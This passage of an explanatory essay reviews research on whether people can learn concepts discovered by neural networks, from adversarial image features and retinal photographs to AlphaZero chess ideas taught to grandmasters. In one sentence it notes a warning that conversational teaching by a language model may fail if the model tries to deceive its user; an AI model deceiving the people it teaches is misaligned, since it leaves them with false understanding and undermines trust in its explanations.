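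Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieved with ordinary photographs, then took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it was 0.67 for robust features and 0.13 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

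The regularity is still real, since networks trained with labels can use it to classify photographs they have never seen. But learners with different tasks do not converge on non-robust features, which is evidence against regarding them as natural abstractions. If Li and colleagues are right, people may lack these features because they have little use for them, not because the features are too large to hold in mind.

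### Whether people respond to the same changes

Some experiments suggest that the changes are partly visible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for 60 to 70 milliseconds. They had designed the changes to fool several networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the retina. People's accuracy fell by about 10 per cent. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the changes generally did not mislead people who had enough time. The same paper reports, however, that common attacks on CIFAR-10 often produce images that people misclassify too, so the supposedly correct label may no longer describe what the image shows.

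Subtle adversarial changes to images can influence people even without time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which of two altered photographs looked more like a given class, such as a cat. People chose the photograph altered towards that class slightly but reliably more often than chance.

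*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compared how small image changes designed with different networks affect people. Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed with ordinary networks had almost no effect on their answers, but those designed with adversarially trained networks severely disrupted them. This fits the two-metric account, in which adversarial training moves a network's metric towards the human one.

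These results should be treated with some caution. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) notes the objection that the choice of images and task can make people and networks look more or less alike. Also, the usual way to find the most effective changes to an image is to calculate how each small change would affect the answer, and nobody can do that for human vision.

On balance, the experiments support the explanation that the eye picks up these patterns very weakly. The participants had not practised on altered photographs, so the experiments don't show how much training would help. Magnifying the changes would probably not be enough, since Li and colleagues report that images containing only non-robust features look like noise. A learner would also need to be told which noise belongs to which class.

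### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples still have no widely accepted explanation, and they propose that superposition may be the main cause. Features in superposition overlap slightly, so an attacker can weakly activate many irrelevant features and produce a large false reading in another. For example, if fifty features are each active at a strength of 0.2, and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.1, the false reading is 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.

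They tested this in small artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 numbers. More superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activity.

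Gorton and Lewis accept the result of the relabelling experiment but interpret it differently. They think an alteration looks like noise because it combines traces of many useful but largely unrelated features. If so, an altered picture of a cat need not contain any single unfamiliar feature that the model associates with deer, and people could fail to recognise the mixture even if they knew every feature in it.

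*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate useful features from faults by testing each adversarial example on four other networks of the same design. An alteration that also changes those networks' answers probably acts on a pattern in the data, while one that doesn't probably exploits a fault in the targeted network. After a flip, crop or slight rotation, standard adversarial examples kept their false class 95 per cent of the time. Examples designed not to fool other networks kept it only 4 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent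 of them went back to the correct class.

Crawford and colleagues found that a sizeable share of the successful adversarial examples with very small alterations exploited faults, while most of those with larger alterations used features of the data. They suggest that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. They also replicated the original relabelling experiment. Researchers still disagree about how many adversarial examples useful features that people don't notice can explain, and about what those features are, but whether such features exist is no longer the main issue.

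### Sex from photographs of the retina

Medical images offer a more direct test of whether people can learn such patterns. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. Among other things, the networks learned to predict the patient's sex, which eye specialists do not normally recognise in such photographs.

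The researchers measured success by the *AUC*, or area under the curve. Here it is the chance that, shown a photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network rates the man's as more likely to be male. Guessing gives 0.5, and the network achieved 0.97. Heat maps showed that the predictions depended most on structures such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Such maps don't show which features of those structures the network used.

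Delavari and colleagues (2023) have since identified some of the signs, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained their own network to recognise sex, studied visualisations of what affected its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine of these held up in a separate set of photographs, and five held up again in a further set. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total and had more branches and junctions. They also covered more of the upper part of the retina on the side nearest the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

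The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these signs. Before the training, the ophthalmologists recognised a patient's sex no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without expertise. Afterwards they did significantly better, so they had already been able to see at least part of the pattern and had lacked only the training. The signs also take little working memory, since a person can trace vessels and count branches one at a time.

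This is good evidence for one pattern, but it has two limits. Teaching people named signs worked, but that doesn't show they would have found the signs themselves from labelled photographs. The five differences also may not account for everything a highly accurate network uses. The rest could be more differences of the same kind, details too fine to see, or something wider.

### Recorded race from X-rays

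In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists do not normally recognise race from these images, and nobody has yet explained how the networks do it.

The researchers tested several simple explanations. Body-mass index predicted recorded race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses and breast density each reached 0.61. No single region of the body was essential, and the networks remained accurate when the researchers removed much of either the fine detail or the coarse shading from the images. The networks could still predict race from some images that people no longer recognised as X-rays.

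Networks may predict race from chest X-rays partly through cues unrelated to anatomy. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects these predictions. If patients of different races tend to have their X-rays taken under different conditions, a network can learn those conditions. A person could learn them too, once someone had identified them.

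The filtering tests also bear on working memory, because they make it unlikely that the networks relied on a single very wide pattern. If the networks had needed to combine many widely separated parts of an image, removing a large part of the information should have ruined their predictions, much as hiding one switch ruins a parity rule. It did not, so the information seems to be present many times over. A small region or a narrow range of detail could still contain an intricate pattern.

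The images that people could not recognise as X-rays suggest that some of the signs are too faint or too fine for the eye. But Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could learn the distinction by practising on labelled X-rays, so their study can't separate a limit of human vision from a lack of training.

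## Attempts to teach people what machines have learned

The most direct way to find out whether people can learn a machine's concept is to try to teach it to them. Researchers taught the ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's. Others have tried to teach people logical rules, game strategies and chess ideas taken from inside a network.

### Michie's criterion

In 1988 Donald Michie, who had worked with Roycroft on the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, proposed three standards for a learning program. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) sets them out as follows:

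- Weak: the program's predictions become more accurate as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as written rules.
- Ultra-strong: it also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most modern machine learning meets only the weak standard, and that includes AlphaGo.

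The ultra-strong standard requires comparing two groups of people. Both study the training examples, and one also gets the machine's rule. If that group does better on new cases, studying the examples can't explain the difference, because both groups did it.

In 2018, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues turned this standard into an experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They defined a rule's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people from a given group classify new cases after studying the rule briefly and then putting it away. People who do well must have remembered the rule, since they can't look at it again. But a low score may only reflect the short study time. A rule that takes a month to learn would score low even if everyone could eventually use it perfectly.

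### Rules that people could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules written in logic. Such a program sometimes invents a term to shorten its rules. For example, a program with only the terms "mother" and "father" needs four rules to define a grandparent: mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father. With a new term for "mother or father", it needs only three: two to define the term and one stating that a grandparent is a parent's parent. For great-grandparents, the new term reduces eight rules to three.

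But the program may call its new term something like "p1" instead of "parent", so a reader has to work out what the term means. In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people's understanding depended on whether the program contained terms without meaningful names, as well as on its complexity. This fits Lage and colleagues' finding that newly defined terms slow readers down.

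In the second experiment, a program called Metagol taught people a concept about relations between things. People could not learn the concept from a set of examples, but they could correctly apply the definition that Metagol produced. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some relational concepts are hard for people to acquire but easy to understand once they have an abstract explanation. People can hold these concepts in mind, though a researcher who had only watched them struggle with the examples might have thought the concepts too large.

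### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

An accurate explanation can also leave people worse off than no explanation. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai and colleagues taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different layout, so people can't simply use what they know about the original.

An older disguise of the same game shows how much this can hide. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Few people see at once that this is noughts and crosses, but the winning sets of three are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of this square:

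| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In the Island Game experiments, some participants saw explanations in words and pictures along with the training examples. The explanations were based on a strategy that a machine had learned, and some helped people while others harmed them. To predict which explanations would help, Ai and colleagues proposed a *cognitive window* with two limits. The rule must be small enough for the people concerned to learn. It must also take no more effort to apply than their own way of finding the answer, or they gain nothing from it. Several experiments, with participants of various backgrounds, supported the proposal.

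The 31-term sum for the panel of switches is always correct, but it would fall outside this window. Anyone who used it in a hurry would probably make more mistakes than someone guessing at the pattern. People who failed to learn from the sum might still be able to learn the parity rule. The window applies to a particular explanation and group of people, so the same concept may fall outside it when explained one way and inside it when explained another.

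The order of lessons matters too. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) used merging and sorting as an example of material people can learn in steps. One way to sort a list is to split it, sort each half and merge the results, so someone who can merge two sorted lists already knows most of the method. People who also studied explanations from machine-learned rules improved their problem-solving strategies.

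*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later paper with nearly the same title as Muggleton's, found that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

The logic programs consisted of explicit rules, so the experimenters knew what they were trying to teach. AlphaZero doesn't produce such rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues therefore had to find concepts inside the network before teaching them to people.

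They looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, and gave AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of such knowledge. They assumed that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and looked for concepts that motivate a plan lasting several moves.

The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a lower-rated line. At each step, the network produces a list of activations z. They measured how strongly a direction v was present by multiplying each number in z by the matching number in v and adding the results. They looked for directions that were more strongly present along the preferred line at every step, and chose the one whose numbers had the smallest sum of absolute values. This makes most of the numbers zero, so the concept involves only part of the network.

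Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations of (2, 1, 5) on the preferred line and (1, 3, 5) on the other. The direction (1, 0, 0) would be enough to score the preferred line higher, because it gives 2 for that line and 1 for the other. A real layer of AlphaZero has up to 16,384 units, and one comparison leaves many possible directions, so the researchers added more comparisons, using worse lines that branched off one or more moves later. If a plan worked by preventing something, they reversed the comparison.

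The researchers also chose starting positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of it preferred different moves, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, and should score about 61 per cent against the other.

### Screening for concepts that are new and teachable

Many of the directions found in this way represent ideas that people already have, or apply to only one position. The researchers removed these with two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept:

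1. They collected positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They called these positions prototypes.
2. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. It was the latest version whose favourite move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's move preferences on some of the prototypes.
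4. They tested it on the rest.

The student improved much more when trained on the prototypes than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played the test positions as well as a version of AlphaZero that had between 10,000 and 250,000 more rounds of ordinary training. Filtering the candidate concepts with this test removed 97.6 per cent of them.

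The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games into the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first k human directions, and again from the first k AlphaZero directions. The novelty score is

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions.

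For example, suppose the concept is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The best reconstruction from the human games is (3, 0), with an error of 4. The best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), with an error of 3. The novelty score is the difference between the errors, 1. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

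Another measurement suggested that there was something new to find. In one late layer, describing AlphaZero's games took 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for human games. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, with 728 independent directions against 730 in human games.

The novelty score compares games, so it can miss ideas that people know but don't play. A champion may avoid a familiar idea because she believes it is bad. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a chess concept is new to people, partly because any description in ordinary words will resemble ideas people already have.

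### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in puzzles taken from the prototypes. In the second, they studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. Each player had a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

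| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

On one of these concepts, a grandmaster went from none correct out of four to two. In one of the first puzzles, he chose to bring a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop further forward, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, though the same sacrifice would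 lose if the pawn had not advanced.

Every grandmaster knows the ideas of provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but AlphaZero surprised the players by how and when it combined them. One called a move "useful" but its follow-up "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position and don't look for others there. If so, the grandmasters already had most of the chunks they needed and had to learn a new way to combine them, which would help explain how they made progress from so few examples.

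### How much the chess result shows

Schut and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But their other figures (eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles) imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts, unless the researchers calculated it in some other way. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be luck but is much weaker evidence.

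The study's main text describes no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The players may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious moves. When they tested the student network, they guarded against the same problem by also training it on random positions. In a matching test for people, some grandmasters would see AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions.

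The study falls short of Michie's ultra-strong standard because it had no group that studied without the machine's help, and because the players were given examples without being told what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept in the bishop puzzle themselves and found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for that concept shared.

The researchers' filters removed nearly all the candidates before any person saw them, so the success rate of eight out of 13 is not an estimate of what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Some of the discarded candidates were presumably worthless, but others may have been real concepts that a student network could not learn from a few dozen positions. The method also misses any concept that the network doesn't represent as a single direction with few non-zero numbers.

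On the other hand, the student network had the same structure as the teacher and could adjust all its weights, so it might have learned a concept with far too many interacting parts for a grandmaster. The champions' success on more than half the concepts therefore matters, because if they really did learn these concepts, people can store them, even though they came from a program that no person can beat.

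### Passing a strategy from person to person

People can also lose a concept if those who have learned it can't pass it on. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,155 people, who played a game on a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Each link was worth between −50 and 400 points. Each player made ten moves and could see the links leading out of a node only after reaching it.

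The links worth 400 points lay behind three links that each took away 50 points. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted three early losses could earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. A small neural network learned to accept the early losses after about five minutes of training, although, like the players, it was shown only the next links.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, trained models took three of the eight places in the first generation. Everyone in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's solutions to four networks, copied them and then tried the same networks themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, and their solutions became lessons for the next generation.

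None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted to the end in nine of these 15 populations and died out in the other six. Even in the last generation, which was four steps away from the machines, people in these populations scored about 229 points more than people in the populations without machines. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each later generation wrote down that accepting losses is worthwhile. They had not read this in earlier participants' notes, because the researchers never passed those notes on.

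A strategy can survive in a group even if many members fail to learn it. If each learner has a 70 per cent chance of picking it up, it will pass down a chain of four learners, each taught by the one before, only 24 per cent of the time. But if eight people learn from someone who has it, the chance that all eight fail is less than one in 10,000. The choice of teacher also matters, since in Brinkmann and colleagues' computer simulation, adding machines made no lasting difference if learners picked their teachers at random.

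This is strong evidence that people can keep a strategy they would almost never have found. It provides little evidence about large concepts, because "accept some losses early" is a very short rule. People missed it because they dislike losses and had only a few attempts.

The pilot experiments bear more directly on whether some concepts are too large for people to hold in mind. People found the best strategy without help when it was simple, but could neither learn it nor pass it on when it required a long and exact sequence of moves. This may have been because they lacked time to form chunks, if the pilots were as short as the main experiment. People in that experiment typically spent less than 14 minutes on the study, whereas Steve Faloon practised for more than 230 hours before he could repeat 79 digits.

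### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. Shin and colleagues (2023) studied players' decisions before and after superhuman programs appeared. Brinkmann and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests people now play significantly better as a result. They add that opening moves have also changed, though more subtly and in ways that look less alien given the game's history.

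A player might improve by memorising a program's replies in common openings, using a program to find mistakes in her own games, or learning a new concept from its moves. Memorised openings show only that people can store moves. A new concept should also help in positions that neither the player nor her teachers have seen before, like those in the grandmasters' puzzles. There was also no control group, since all players gained access to strong programs at about the same time.

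Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use its predictions, but so far it has not given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. Brinkmann and colleagues present it as an example of a discovery that people cannot learn or preserve, but add that this may change. The lack of new intuitions so far doesn't show that AlphaFold contains an irreducibly wide concept.

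### New words and conversations

Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles because they had no words for the concepts they had found. In 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed creating new words for such concepts. Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, until the model uses the word for the intended concept. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give the example of a word for "machine good", which describes answers the model itself rates as good. Someone could then ask the model for "machine good" answers and compare them with answers that people like.

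In a follow-up, researchers asked models to describe such words in ordinary language. One can check a description by giving it to a model in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaves the same way. But this, like the work on coined words so far, tests models rather than people, and a description that works on a model might mean little to a person. To show that people had learned the word, someone would have to test whether they can apply it to new cases.

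A new word alone also doesn't make a concept narrower. Like the label for a chunk in chess, it is useful only to someone who has already learned what it stands for.

Kim and colleagues hope that conversation will help people learn what such words mean. They propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model tracks what the user knows and adjusts its explanations over many turns. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. In their example, a conversational version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It designs puzzles that lead towards a concept labelled "super_chess_37" and answers the player's questions.

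The example is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues offer a proposal rather than results from human learners. They expect such methods to be hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson. No two lessons are the same, so researchers will struggle to repeat an experiment or find out which part of it helped. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners where appropriate. That could help improve the lessons, but a language model's memory differs from a person's, so the model's success would not show that a person could learn the same thing.

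A learner might also finish a conversation satisfied but wrong about the model's concept. Kim and colleagues warn that the approach may leave out important parts of a model's behaviour and may be unsuitable if the model is trying to deceive its user. Even an honest model could teach a simpler concept that is useful because it gives the right answer in most cases, but that differs from the model's own.

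### Interpreting success and failure

If people who have been taught a concept can apply it correctly to new cases without the machine's help, and do so more often than untaught people, they have stored the concept or something close to it. One convincing success is enough to show that people can store a concept, even if it looked strange at first and few people could have found it.

Failure is much harder to interpret. The grandmasters made no progress on five concepts, and we can't tell from their scores whether those concepts had too many interacting parts to hold in mind or whether there was another reason. Each phase had only about four puzzles per concept, so a player could have learned something and still missed the puzzles that tested it. The players also had a fixed amount of time, and Schut and colleagues think they might have gained more from studying without a limit or from playing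 the positions out against AlphaZero. They had only examples to learn from, like the people who failed to find Metagol's concept until they saw its definition. A player may even have understood AlphaZero's idea but rejected it out of habit, because it gave up too much material. Or the direction in the network may not have represented one concept, in which case there was nothing for a person to learn.

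## Results that would tell the cases apart

Several kinds of measurement on the same concept could show whether it is a storable concept, an irreducibly wide concept or an incompressible regularity, because each should give a different combination of results. A failure to learn the concept can't distinguish these cases.

### Three panels of 12 switches

Three hypothetical panels each have 12 switches and a lamp. A switch counts as 1 when on and −1 when off, so the product of two switches is 1 if their positions match and −1 if they differ.

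The grouped panel has three groups of four switches. Each of the six pairs in a group has a link, a fixed number that is either 1 or −1. To judge a group, a person multiplies the product of each pair's values by its link, adds the six results and notes only whether the total is positive. The person then combines the three yes-or-no summaries in the same way, using one link for each pair of groups, to work out whether the lamp lights. There are 18 links within groups and 3 between them, and nobody has to consider more than four things together.

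On the ungrouped panel, the twelve switches form 66 pairs. Each pair contributes separately to a total, with no pattern among the contributions, and the lamp lights if the total is positive. On the random panel, for each of the 4,096 possible settings, a coin toss decided whether the lamp would light.

There are 5,775 ways to divide 12 switches into three groups of four, so specifying the grouping takes about 13 bits. The grouped rule also needs one bit for each of its 21 links, for a total of about 34 bits. The ungrouped rule takes 66 bits and the random one about 4,096.

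People can memorise 66 links. A child who learns the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 learns the products of 66 pairs of different numbers. Someone who had memorised the links could work through them while keeping a running total, so the ungrouped panel isn't irreducibly wide, even though it lacks useful chunks. With 40,000 switches there would be about 800 million links. A network with a billion weights could store them, but a person adding them up one by one would need more steps than the roughly 525 million that fit in a working lifetime. That rule would be irreducibly wide unless it had a shortcut.

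### What each case predicts

The following predictions come from the definitions of the three cases, not from experiments.

| Measurement | Storable concept | Irreducibly wide concept | Incompressible regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an explanation with a fixed faithfulness, as researchers add new terms | Drops sharply once they have the right terms | Levels off far above the length of the model's own form | Grows with the number of inputs it covers |
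| People's answers after long practice | Correct on new examples, after a delay and without paper; a second task interferes less as practice continues | Little better than guessing on new examples; paper allows at most very slow answers | Correct only on examples they have memorised; paper helps only as a list |
| Information lost when at most four short summaries replace the parts | Little, if the grouping is right | A lot, whatever the grouping | A lot, whatever the grouping |
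| Smallest student network that can carry the concept | Small, and correct on new examples | Small compared with a list of cases, and correct on new examples | Grows with the number of cases, and guesses on new ones |

No single row is enough to identify an irreducibly wide concept. Summaries would fail for a random table too, and a small student network could also learn a storable concept. The combination to look for is a small network that answers new cases correctly, a large loss from every set of summaries, and people who still fail after long practice.

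### Length against faithfulness

To draw the curve of explanation length against faithfulness, researchers would explain the same network several times with different sets of terms. They must count the definitions of those terms in the length, because otherwise they could define one word to mean "whatever this network does" and use it as the whole explanation.

Gross and colleagues have measured something close to this curve for their small transformers that report the largest of four numbers. They counted the arithmetic operations in each proof and the accuracy it guaranteed:

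| Method of proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use a simplified account of each path | 2 million | 70.2% |

Separating the paths through the model made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. A storable concept is expected to produce this kind of sharp drop in proof length. Making the proof another 16 times shorter reduced the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points, largely because of small, patternless errors, so the curve of proof length against accuracy can level off even if the model's main method is simple.

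*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity in such proofs, and counts an explanation as good if it improves that tradeoff. By that standard, a new term should shorten the explanation at the same accuracy. But operations in a proof are not the same as bits in a person's vocabulary, and nobody has plotted this tradeoff for a capable language model.

### A long learning experiment

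A convincing test of human learning would run for months. It would compare the two groups that Michie's ultra-strong standard requires, giving one the best available explanation. Some weeks later, both groups would answer new cases, with and without paper. They would also answer some while doing a second task that occupies working memory, such as tracking a changing series of digits.

Testing people on new cases shows whether they have only memorised the old ones, and testing them after a delay shows whether they have kept the concept in long-term memory. If they succeed with paper but fail without it, they may be following a procedure whose parts they haven't combined into chunks.

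The second task should hurt beginners' performance on the grouped panel, because they have to hold four switches in mind. The interference should shrink as each group becomes a familiar chunk. Lasting interference is weaker evidence of great width, because even people who understand multiplication struggle to multiply 47 by 86 while remembering a telephone number.

Researchers have run only parts of this experiment. Faloon practised long enough, but on lists of digits, while Halford's participants judged interactions without long practice. The grandmasters' test used new puzzles but had no comparison group and no second task.

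### Summaries and small networks

The summary test measures how much of a concept remains when a few short summaries replace its parts. The summaries need a size limit, because one that listed all four switches in a group would keep all the information without shortening it. On the grouped panel, three yes-or-no summaries preserve the answer exactly.

Dividing the ungrouped panel into three groups of four leaves only 18 of its 66 links within groups. Summaries that give each group's total keep those 18 links but lose the other 48, and with them 73 per cent of the variation in the grand total when all settings are equally likely. Other summaries might keep more, so a researcher would need to search for the best ones before reporting a loss.

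In the student-network test, researchers would train smaller and smaller networks to imitate the original and test them on new inputs. A student of the ungrouped panel can get all 4,096 settings right by storing 66 numbers, whereas a student of the random panel has to store nearly the whole table. The smallest student they find gives only an upper limit on the size needed, since training may miss a smaller one. The student network in the chess study was as large as its teacher, so its success doesn't show whether a smaller one would have worked.

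A student that must pass everything through four narrow channels would combine both tests. If it performed much worse than an unrestricted student of the same size, the concept would probably not break up into a few short summaries. I don't know of any such test on a concept from a capable network.

### Concepts without a human name

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose searching for distinctions that a language model uses but people have no adequate concept for. They call these *xeno-representations* and separate them from ideas that people were merely unlikely to think of.

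In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers about language models to combinations of 273 recurring ideas. One model scored whether a combination made sense as a paper, and another scored whether existing researchers were in a position to propose it. Using only data from before 2025, they selected less than one per cent of the possible combinations, and these appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, giving weight to how unlikely researchers were to propose them raised the rate to 3.24 times chance. People wrote the 2025 papers, so people could come up with the combinations found in them, even where few researchers were well placed to do so.

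Pierucci and colleagues support the stronger possibility with a counting argument. If a network could be in infinitely many internal states, there would be more ways to divide those states into two classes than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no description at all. Real networks have finitely many states, so every division can be described, though some descriptions are very long. The 12 switches, for example, have 4,096 settings, which allow 2^4096 different rules, and fewer than one in a thousand of these rules can be stated in under 4,086 bits. So nearly all the rules that are hard to describe are like the random panel and have no short form for a machine either. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which distinctions trained models use.

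The more useful part of their proposal is the separation of identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a pattern of activity, change it and measure the effect before they know what it means. Pierucci and colleagues suggest three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers find the same structure repeatedly in a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it affects the model's later computation or behaviour.
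- Attempts to describe its meaning give weak or unstable results, although the structure itself is stable.

They recommend comparing each change with random changes of the same size and confirming any effect on data not used in the search. Their examples are hypothetical, such as a feature that responds both to a deceptive promise and to a late branch in a computer program, and they report no experiment of their own.

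These criteria would not separate a concept people can store from an irreducibly wide one. The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters might have met all three criteria before anyone understood it, since automatic labels often failed to describe what its features were doing. After identifying a candidate, researchers would still need the four measurements to find out whether people can learn it.

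### Concepts that distort one another

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to detect that a list of human concepts is incomplete. In its example, someone who believes the Earth is flat tracks the distances to the North and South Poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver who goes deeper into the ocean gets closer to both poles. The two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other because a third, depth, is missing.

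The method gives each pair of concepts a similarity between −1 and 1. Suppose the two known concepts have a similarity of −0.6, and an unnamed feature inside the network has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with them. Since both known concepts have a negative similarity to the feature, they should have a positive similarity to each other, like the product of −0.5 and −0.4. Their similarity is negative, so the three are *frustrated*, and the size of the product, 0.2, measures how frustrated they are.

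The result depends on the metric. Parisini and colleagues used a task-based measure, giving more weight to activation directions that affect the network's answer in uncertain cases. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, this measure showed significantly more frustration for a round Earth than for a flat one. Ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish the two.

They also created 600 artificial datasets and trained *concept bottleneck models*, which must reach their answers through a supplied list of concepts. These models were less accurate when a missing concept opposed the relations among the known ones than when it reinforced them. Unrestricted networks did about equally well in both cases, so the opposition had not made the task itself harder.

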